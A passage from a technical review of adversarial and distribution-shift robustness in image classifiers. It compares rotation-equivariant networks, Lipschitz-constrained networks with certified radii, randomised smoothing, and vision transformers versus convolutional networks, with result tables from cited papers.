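Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues had reported the opposite relationship between symmetry and robustness in *Can we have it all?* (NeurIPS 2021). They trained ordinary networks and their quarter-turn equivariant counterparts on randomly rotated images. As they widened the range of angles step by step, both kinds of network became more invariant to rotation and less robust to PGD. For an ordinary VGG16 trained on the full range, the prediction changed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of only 2/255. The average distance from an image to the decision boundary also shrank, as it does for the shift-invariant dot classifier.

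The next table shows the results of combining rotation with adversarial training in an ordinary VGG16. The PGD budget is 8/255, and the last column uses random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Clean images | PGD | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Ordinary, on rotated images | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
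| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| Adversarial, then ordinary on rotated images | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Ordinary on rotated images, then both with rising difficulty | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

A network trained for one kind of robustness and then the other loses the first, as the fifth row shows. Increasing the range of angles and the attack budget together gives a better compromise but still falls well short of the best figure in each column. Using more PGD steps made little difference. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, going from 10 steps to 100 lowered the adversarially trained network's score from 45.05% to 43.27%.

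Training on rotated images lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 12 points, mostly because the network recognised fewer images even without an attack. Its clean accuracy fell by 25 points. Among the images it classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards rose from about 56% to about 60%, so these results don't show that rotation made the network easier to attack.

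The experiments also raised invariance through training, so we can learn little from them about invariance that comes from architecture alone. Even the equivariant networks had to be trained on rotated images to become nearly invariant. The MNIST network feeds its four orientations into fully connected layers without pooling over them, so its architecture doesn't guarantee the same answer when an image is rotated. A direct test would attack two networks that differ only in the final pooling step.

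Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for artificial data. Each example has one strong feature that agrees with the label with probability p, and many weak features that a small perturbation can reverse. If p is 0.7, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 70% both under attack and on rotated data. Any classifier that reaches 97% on rotated data has to use the weak features, so it scores at most 58% under attack.

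*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) also uses an artificial task, but the conflict there has a different cause. To resist small pixel changes, a model must rely on a single strong feature, but an attacker who may rotate and shift the image can hide that feature among the others. To resist that attacker, the model must ignore every place where the feature might be. The two proofs show that a conflict is possible, but photographs may contain features that survive both kinds of change.

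### Images that really are turned

Built-in rotation symmetry should help most when images are rotated. Dumont and colleagues tried rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10 images that their networks had classified correctly. These rotations fooled the ordinary ResNet 77.9% of the time and the version with quarter-turn symmetry 52.1% of the time. Adding shifts of up to three pixels raised the rates to 88.4% and 70.1%.

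The rates for both networks look far too high. Kamath and colleagues' ordinary VGG16 still classified 34% of images correctly when they were rotated by any angle, so only the direction of the difference is very informative. A network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry has no guaranteed symmetry at 10 degrees, so the gain must come from what it learned with its shared filters. The other results were mixed. A different rotation-equivariant design reduced the rate on ImageNet only from 6.8% to 5.7%, and on MNIST a Harmonic Network was fooled more than three times as often as an ordinary network.

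Training can also teach a network to handle rotation. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training set gives only a little protection against the worst rotation and shift, while training on the worst cases helps much more. They also found that gradient attacks can't reliably find the worst rotation, so an evaluation that uses only PGD-style steps may miss it. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) added a training penalty for answers that change when the image is transformed. On CIFAR-10, this reduced errors under worst-case transformations by a relative 20% with the same amount of computation, and the networks outperformed handcrafted equivariant ones.

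Architecture still has two advantages. It can guarantee invariance, and it saves computation. *Training or Architecture? (2021)* gives photographs of skin lesions as an example where exact invariance to rotation is desirable, since a lesion has no right way up. The paper also estimates that training on the worst of ten transformed samples takes about five times as much effort as ordinary training.

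In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that is equivariant to quarter-turn rotations. They trained it and the standard ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets, and the equivariant version was more accurate on all nine, by 10.26 points on average. They then took the networks trained on three of these datasets and tested them on images from other sources.

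| Training images | New test images | Gain on validation images | Gain on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | Tsinghua Dogs | 15.2 points | 15.3 points |
| PCam, tissue slides | Camelyon17, slides from several hospitals | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| SUN397, scenes | Places365 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |

The gains on the new images are useful in practice and about as large as those on images from the original source. The equivariant network was the better classifier overall, but there is no sign that its symmetry made it more resistant to the change of source.

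### Whether the advantage lasts at scale

The equivariant ConvNeXt's advantage shrinks by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training set size, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. Hölzl and colleagues also pretrained both versions on ImageNet, which has over a million images, and fine-tuned them on each dataset. The ordinary version then led by 2.84 points on average. It also led by 4.45 points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the ImageNet classes. Without pretraining, an equivariant transformer beat its ordinary counterpart by a similar average margin of 10.54 points, but the decline in its advantage with dataset size was not statistically significant.

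The equivariant ConvNeXt gained the most, 27.87 points, on photographs of aircraft, although aircraft nearly always appear upright. It gained the least on tissue slides, which have no natural orientation. Dataset size explains part of this difference, since the tissue dataset was the largest of the nine. But even upright photographs contain edges and corners that point in many directions, so a network can benefit from sharing filters between orientations without seeing rotated objects.

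Equivariance reduced the number of weights by a factor of six, but at first the network processed images at less than half the speed of the ordinary version. It caught up only after the researchers reorganised the calculations for the graphics processor.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with a network equivariant to all rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. Both predicted how solid objects move and collide in a simulation, a problem where the symmetry is exact. With few examples, the equivariant network was more accurate, but the ordinary one largely caught up when it trained for long enough on randomly transformed copies of the examples.

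The equivariant network kept its advantage, however, as computation increased. Brehmer and colleagues varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data, and the equivariant network had the lower error by a similar factor at every budget. But the operation counts were theoretical, and two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used many small operations that ran inefficiently. The largest budget was also less than a hundredth of what Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best CIFAR-10 classifier.

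Designers of large molecular models have sometimes decided against equivariance, even though rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry. Brehmer and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take. Both teams found no benefit from equivariant architectures and trained ordinary networks on randomly rotated examples. These cases show that an exact symmetry in the problem is not enough reason to build it into the network. They don't directly contradict the simulation results, because the tasks and networks differ.

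### When the symmetry is false

A network that has to ignore orientation can't use the fact that the sky is usually above the ground. Hölzl and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding a final step to their equivariant network that made its output invariant to quarter-turns. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the invariant network's accuracy was 27.72%, compared with 35.79% for the ordinary network, but it beat the ordinary network on the other eight datasets.

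Without the invariant final step, the same network reached 38.53% accuracy on SUN397. In this version, the classifier receives a separate set of features for each of the four orientations and can learn to treat them differently. To check that it did, Hölzl and colleagues replaced the classifier's four sets of weights with their average. Accuracy fell by 9.19 points across the nine datasets, or by 4.90 points in the networks pretrained on ImageNet.

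In a simulation, the designer can sometimes restore a broken symmetry by adding an input. Gravity, for example, breaks rotational symmetry because objects still fall downward when the scene is turned on its side. Brehmer and colleagues give the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotate that direction with the scene, which makes the symmetry exact again. Photographs seldom come with this information.

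Leaving out the invariant step also removes the guarantee that the network will give the same answer when an image is rotated. After a quarter-turn, the more accurate version of the equivariant ConvNeXt gave the same answer on only 69% of images, barely more than the ordinary network's 66%. An ordinary network trained on rotated images gave the same answer on 90%, but that training lowered its accuracy on upright images by 7.71 points on average.

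## Networks whose slope is bounded by construction

Every layer of a Lipschitz network is built to limit how steep the network's slope can be, which built-in rotation symmetry doesn't do. The structural prior of these networks is that a small change to an image should cause only a small change in the class scores. The limit on slope makes it possible to prove that a particular answer is robust.

### From a slope to a guarantee

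A function f that turns an image into class scores has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of images x and x′. Suppose L = 1 and the score for "cat" is ahead of every other score by m. An attacker who wants "dog" to catch up does best to lower the cat score by m/2 and raise the dog score by m/2. The length of that change is √(m²/4 + m²/4), or m/√2, and because L = 1, the image has to change by at least as much. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below m/√2 can therefore change the answer. For other values of L, this certified radius is

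r = m / (√2 · L).

With a lead of m = 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.42. The most common test radius for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or 0.14, which requires a lead of only 0.2.

The network already computes the lead when it classifies an image, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. The certificate doesn't depend on an attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a large enough certified radius, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

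A large lead for the correct class is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the correct class leads by 10.2, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

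### Limiting every layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, so designers limit the constant of each layer instead. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most W can stretch any input. The product rule can greatly overestimate the constant for a chain of such layers. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, their effects cancel and the true constant is 1, but the product rule gives 4. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect the input without changing its length, so the rule is exact for any chain of them.

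The activation function between layers matters too. ReLU has constant 1 but can greatly shorten its input. For example, it turns (3, −4), of length 5, into (3, 0), of length 3. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort values in pairs, turning (−4, 3) into (3, −4), or take absolute values, and both operations preserve length. Brau and colleagues report that a stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can't reproduce even the absolute-value function at full slope. Networks with skip connections avoid this restriction and can approximate any single-output function with constant 1. It is unknown whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier needs.

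### From Parseval networks to LipNeXt

Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. They added a penalty to the training loss,

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Because training has to balance this penalty against classification errors, the weights end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so. Small excesses multiply: if each of 50 layers has a constant of 1.05, the product rule gives 11.5.

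Later designs enforced the limit exactly. One method trains an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network uses exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for any θ. Convolutions are harder, and several designs have to convert every layer's input into spatial frequencies and back.

These networks were much less accurate than ordinary ones. A well-known example from 2021, built with an orthogonal construction called the Cayley transform, reached 74.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. One reason is that a layer may use less slope than the limit allows. If each of 20 layers passes on only 90% of the difference between two images, the whole network passes on 12%, and its leads are correspondingly small. Another reason is that the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal limited the networks' size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most had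 at most 32 million weights and often couldn't fit even the CIFAR-100 training images.

LipNeXt makes orthogonality cheaper. Its matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a matrix that is very nearly a rotation:

X ← X · exp(A), with exp(A) ≈ I + A + ½A² when A is small.

Here A is an update matrix whose transpose is −A. The approximation introduces small errors, so after each pass through the training images, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

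LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. A small filter on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves the length of every input only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one place, some in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Each block also adds learned numbers that mark position, to break the shift symmetry that convolution provides, and this raises accuracy by 0.7 points.

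The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. BRONet, from 2025, was the strongest earlier design overall.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
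| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At equal size, LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet is small at a radius of 36/255 and grows as the radius increases. Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding synthetic images helps more than changing the architecture. With these images, the largest LipNeXt comes within about two points of an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images.

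The remaining gap is much wider on ImageNet. With two billion weights, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% clean accuracy with roughly an eightieth of the weights. BRONet, trained with synthetic images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million weights. The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million weights. However, this LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of only 41.0%.

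### Choosing the constant

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 32 also multiplies its leads and its Lipschitz constant L by 32, so its answers and certified radii stay the same. The choice of L matters only because of the training loss. If L = 1 and the correct class leads nine tied rivals by 0.6, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the correct class just 17%. The loss is therefore still high, although the answer is correct and has a certified radius of 0.42. Training keeps enlarging such leads and puts less weight on images that the network still gets wrong. With L = 32, the same image would have a lead of 19.2 and a probability of almost 100%, so training could concentrate on the harder images. This helps explain why many early networks, with L fixed at 1, lost so much accuracy.

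*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to set the constant L during training. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. After each pass through the training images, LiST divides the network's scores by a number T, chosen so that confidence best matches accuracy on images held out for this purpose. It then replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1, so the limit on its slope falls. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

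All the networks in the next table are versions of ResNet-18 tested on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, more than three times the certified radius in the last column.

| Network | Clean | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | none |
| Adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
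| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, larger leads required | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

With this loss, L = 1, the traditional choice, is worse than L = 4 in every column. The basic LiST network is well calibrated, but it certifies barely half as many images as the network with L = 4, and another table in the paper lists it at only 25.78% in what appears to be the same setting. For the last row, Chiron and colleagues subtracted 3 from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to widen that score's lead over the others. This restores the certificates but lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points.

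The network with L = 128 has almost no certified accuracy, but it still classifies a third of the images correctly under a much larger attack, so most of its robustness is uncertified. Adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under attack, nearly nine points above the best Lipschitz network here, but it provides no proof of robustness.

### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can also provide certificates. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived its standard radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

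r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues explain that this radius is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Averaging over the noise limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ for any original network.

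Smoothing therefore works with networks that have no useful slope limit of their own, such as transformers. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because the weights it applies to its input depend on that input. Smoothing takes a lot of computation, however, because the program cannot calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it from thousands or tens of thousands of noisy copies of each image. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass and has no such chance of error if the software computes the constant correctly.

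Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compared a Lipschitz network with smoothing at labeling every pixel in street scenes. At a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz network guaranteed 81.80% pixel accuracy in about a tenth of a second per image. Smoothing guaranteed 83.13% with 80 passes, which took 62 seconds, but only 53.48% with 60 passes. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing with 120 passes guaranteed 84.84%, compared with 77.34% for the Lipschitz network. Smoothing is the better choice when time doesn't matter, but only the Lipschitz network is fast enough to use in a vehicle or during surgery.

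Smoothing has an advantage partly because it uses a more accurate network. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, on smaller photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give a better guarantee.

Both guarantees here cover only very small changes. A street scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over three million values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over them moves each value by less than a fiftieth of one brightness level out of 255. Even at this radius, a guarantee can be weak. For a network that outlines polyps in images from inside the bowel, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that an attack would make it miss at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels.

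### Why smooth networks may have to be large

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proposed an explanation for the difficulty of combining accuracy with a small slope in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a network with p weights fits n training examples with d input values each, and fits them so closely that it reproduces some of the random errors in the labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

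√(nd / p).

A network needs roughly n weights to fit the labels of n training examples, and roughly nd weights to fit them with a Lipschitz constant near 1, where d is the input dimension.

The proof assumes that the high-dimensional data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. Such a function is so flat that its chance of fitting random errors in n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit the errors, p has to be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

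For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, and for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. But these products are poor targets for a network's size. The law uses a scale on which a whole image has a length of about 1, so its L is not the L of LipNeXt. The proven bound also has a very small constant in front. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) re-derives the law and extends it to networks with several outputs, with a bound that includes a factor of 1/512. Real images also vary in far fewer than d independent ways, which should reduce the number of weights required.

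The result is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved a bound for arbitrary data that grows only as n^(1/d), as More, Das and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Order Matter*. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072 values per image, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains a network.

The law also doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth, since training can still find a steep function, and it doesn't directly apply to new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robustness on test data a "fantastic open problem", and More and colleagues have made some progress on it by relating both to the complexity of the functions a network can represent.

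Experiments with LipNeXt agree with the general prediction that smooth networks benefit from size. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network, which takes about 16 times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no gain, so it also matters where the designer adds the weights.

### What a certificate leaves out

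A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and the answer may still be wrong. A network that confidently mistakes a ship for a truck can have a large certified radius for "truck". The true label can also change inside the radius, as it did for the MNIST network with a proven ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

The certificates of LipNeXt and LiST hold for the ℓ2 norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives a version of the theorem for other norms, but it requires a bound on the slope in the chosen norm, and orthogonal matrices provide one only for ℓ2. An ℓ2 certificate still gives some ℓ∞ protection. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certified radius of 0.42 covers changes of up to about 2/255 in every value, while the common test radius of 36/255 covers only about 0.65/255. An attack that changes every value by the standard limit of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far outside both radii.

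Natural changes are usually larger still. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full range is a change of length 2.8, more than six times the certified radius of 0.42. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the brighter image, though the network may still classify it correctly.

Software errors can also make a certificate false. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the program for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. A common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Methods that approach it from above avoid this error. LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic raises a similar concern, because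 rounding errors can make its matrices slightly non-orthogonal.

Soft penalties on slope don't give a certificate. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a penalty for pairs of nearby points that end up too far apart inside the network. For every requested limit of 0.224 or less, the penalty was still above zero when training ended, so the requested value isn't the network's actual Lipschitz constant.

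### Tests on shifted data

There is little direct evidence on whether limiting a network's slope helps with shifted data. Hu and colleagues report no tests of LipNeXt on corrupted or newly collected images. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits and found that its Lipschitz network was more accurate than the alternatives at every noise level. But noise on handwritten digits is an easy case, much closer to a small perturbation than fog or a new camera is. In object detection, *LipSSD* (2026) cites one earlier study of Lipschitz networks, which tested noise and blur on a two-class set of maritime images. *LipSSD* evaluated its own network against attacks instead.

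DIPNet aims for smoothness without a fixed limit on slope. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, add Gaussian noise to every layer's input, both in training and in use, and average the predictions from several passes through the network. The noise strength is learned during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, some noise distribution lowers the steepest slope of a layer's average output. The theorem doesn't show that training finds that distribution, and it gives no certified radius.

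Hao and colleagues trained vision transformers on images altered with either Gaussian noise or a one-step FGSM attack, then measured accuracy on clean test images. With FGSM-altered training images, DIPNet raised the smallest transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 20.89% to 27.19%. For the largest transformer, DIPNet reached 74.17%, compared with 70.75% for standard training and 77.30% for a network with noise added only to the input image. Hao and colleagues report that DIPNet improves vision transformers "under adversarial attacks", but these image experiments show that it can learn from damaged images and don't measure robustness to attacks on test images. The relevant tests would be PGD, AutoAttack and attacks that average over the network's noise.

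The evidence on natural shift is better, though it comes from tabular data rather than images. In one task, small networks trained to predict air temperature from weather data were tested on data from different conditions. DIPNet reduced the error by 5% to 38% relative to standard training across all nine combinations of network and training-set size. With the full training set and the smallest network, the error fell by 12% on shifted data but only 4% on data like the training data. DIPNet also had a lower error on shifted data when predicting the power use of cargo ships. But these tasks compared DIPNet only with standard training, so the gain may come from training with noise rather than from building noise into every layer.

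## Convolution or attention: image classifiers and Go players

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so an ordinary transformer's design does not limit how steeply its output can change. Even so, several early studies reported that vision transformers were harder to attack than convolutional networks. That would count against convolution, one of the oldest structural priors in the field, because transformers assume less about images.

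### What each design assumes

A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The same matrix turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Each attention layer then computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every patch's vector. The new vector for patch i is a weighted average of all the values,

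Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. If the query of a patch in one corner matches the key of a patch in the opposite corner, the first can draw on the second after a single layer.

In a stack of 3-by-3 convolutions, information moves only one position per layer, so it needs 18 layers to cross a grid 19 positions wide. A transformer applies the same matrices to every patch, so it shares weights between positions as a convolution does, but it drops the convolution's assumption of locality.

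### A comparison at equal size

The early claims came from uneven comparisons. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) points out that two of the studies compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, to a transformer with about 86 million. The models often differed too in their training data, how long they were trained, and the image distortions used in training.

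Bai and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, with about 22 million weights, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The two models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, the transformer's accuracy fell to 22.1% and the ResNet's to 17.8%. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, both fell to zero.

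They then gave both networks adversarial training at 4/255, using a one-step attack to save computation.

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The ResNet is nine points less robust than the transformer when it uses its usual activation function, ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the transformer's activation function, eliminates the gap. GELU multiplies its input x by the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x, so its slope changes gradually near zero, where ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to this smoothness. Adversarial training uses gradients to find its attacked images, and gradients are a worse guide when the slope jumps. K-winners-take-all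 networks had an extreme form of this problem.

The comparison matched the two networks' size, training length and attack, but let each keep the image distortions and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) that suited it. Neither network trained well with the other's recipe. With the ResNet's recipe, the transformer trained stably but scored 8.4 points lower under PGD. The ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. The transformer's own strong image distortions also made its adversarial training collapse, to about 4% robust accuracy, until Bai and colleagues introduced them gradually over the first ten epochs.

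Training also explained a gap in accuracy under patch attacks, which replace small areas of an image with misleading textures. Without adversarial training, the transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy against four patches covering up to a tenth of the image, while the ResNet kept 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. When Bai and colleagues also trained the ResNet with CutMix, its accuracy rose to 49.1%, and adding a set of random distortions raised it to 52.4%. DeiT-S kept its lead only on shifted data, where no change to the ResNet's training could remove it.

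The tie under AutoAttack also depends on the norm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) attacked the adversarially trained models from Bai and colleagues with ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, which neither model had been trained against. The transformer scored 41.40% and the ResNet-50 18.16% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, and 21.82% and 3.90% at an ℓ1 budget of 75. The transformer's robustness therefore carried over much better to these new kinds of attack, though the stronger image distortions used in its training may have contributed.

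### How the network reads its first pixels

Other results from Singh and colleagues suggest that this advantage doesn't require attention. They compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that adopts several features of transformers. Both normally begin with a patch stem, a layer that cuts the image into patches and processes each one separately. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem, a short stack of overlapping 3-by-3 convolutions that shrinks the image in stages. This change restores the assumption of locality at the start of the network and adds very few weights.

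With basic adversarial training from random weights, the small ConvNeXt scored 28.9% against ℓ2 attacks with a patch stem and 40.2% with a convolutional stem. The small ViT scored 35.5% with its usual patch stem. The ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem was therefore more robust to this unfamiliar attack than a standard ViT of similar size.

Against the ℓ∞ attack used in training, the stem matters less than most other choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under AutoAttack at 4/255. The last four rows are for networks that already have the convolutional stem.

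| Change | Small ConvNeXt | Small ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional stem, with basic training | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Convolutional stem, with the full training recipe | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| Starting from an ordinarily trained network | +4.6 | +9.9 |
| Adding strong image distortions | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Training for 300 epochs, up from 50 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Using three to four times as many weights | +6.7 | +6.6 |

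Part of the ViT's 4.1-point gain from the stem may come from extra training. No pretrained networks with the new stem existed, so Singh and colleagues added it to existing ones and trained them normally for another 100 epochs before starting adversarial training. This doesn't affect the 2.6-point gain, because both versions started from random weights.

With the full recipe, the stem still helps small networks substantially against attacks they haven't trained on, adding 10 to 13 points in the ℓ2 norm and 10 to 12 in the ℓ1 norm. But the benefit mostly disappears in larger networks. In a ConvNeXt with 89 million weights, trained for 50 epochs, the stem adds 0.04 points against ℓ∞ attacks and less than two points in the other norms. In a ViT of similar size, it adds two to three points in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and subtracts two in the ℓ1 norm. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem helps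 against unfamiliar attacks.

Among their largest networks, the ranking depends on the attack. After 250 epochs, the ConvNeXt scores 56.14% in the ℓ∞ norm and the ViT 54.66%. But the ViT leads by seven points in the ℓ2 norm and by nine in the ℓ1 norm. They conclude that there is "no clear winner".

### Depth, width and newer designs

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet models. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for some of the models they adversarially trained themselves. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows and shrinks its feature maps in stages, which restores much of the locality that a plain ViT lacks.

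| Network | Type | Weights | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 24 million | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional, deeper | 57 million | 46.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | Convolutional, wider | 66 million | 39.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Newer convolutional | 48 million | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Newer convolutional | 189 million | 60.1% |
| ViT-B | Plain transformer | 83 million | 49.7% |
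| Swin-S | Transformer with local windows | 47 million | 55.6% |
| Swin-L | Transformer with local windows | 187 million | 62.3% |

Adding depth to the ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy by 12.6 points, while adding width raised it by only 5.2, although the wider network has more weights. LipNeXt had shown the reverse, but its layers are much more strictly constrained, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

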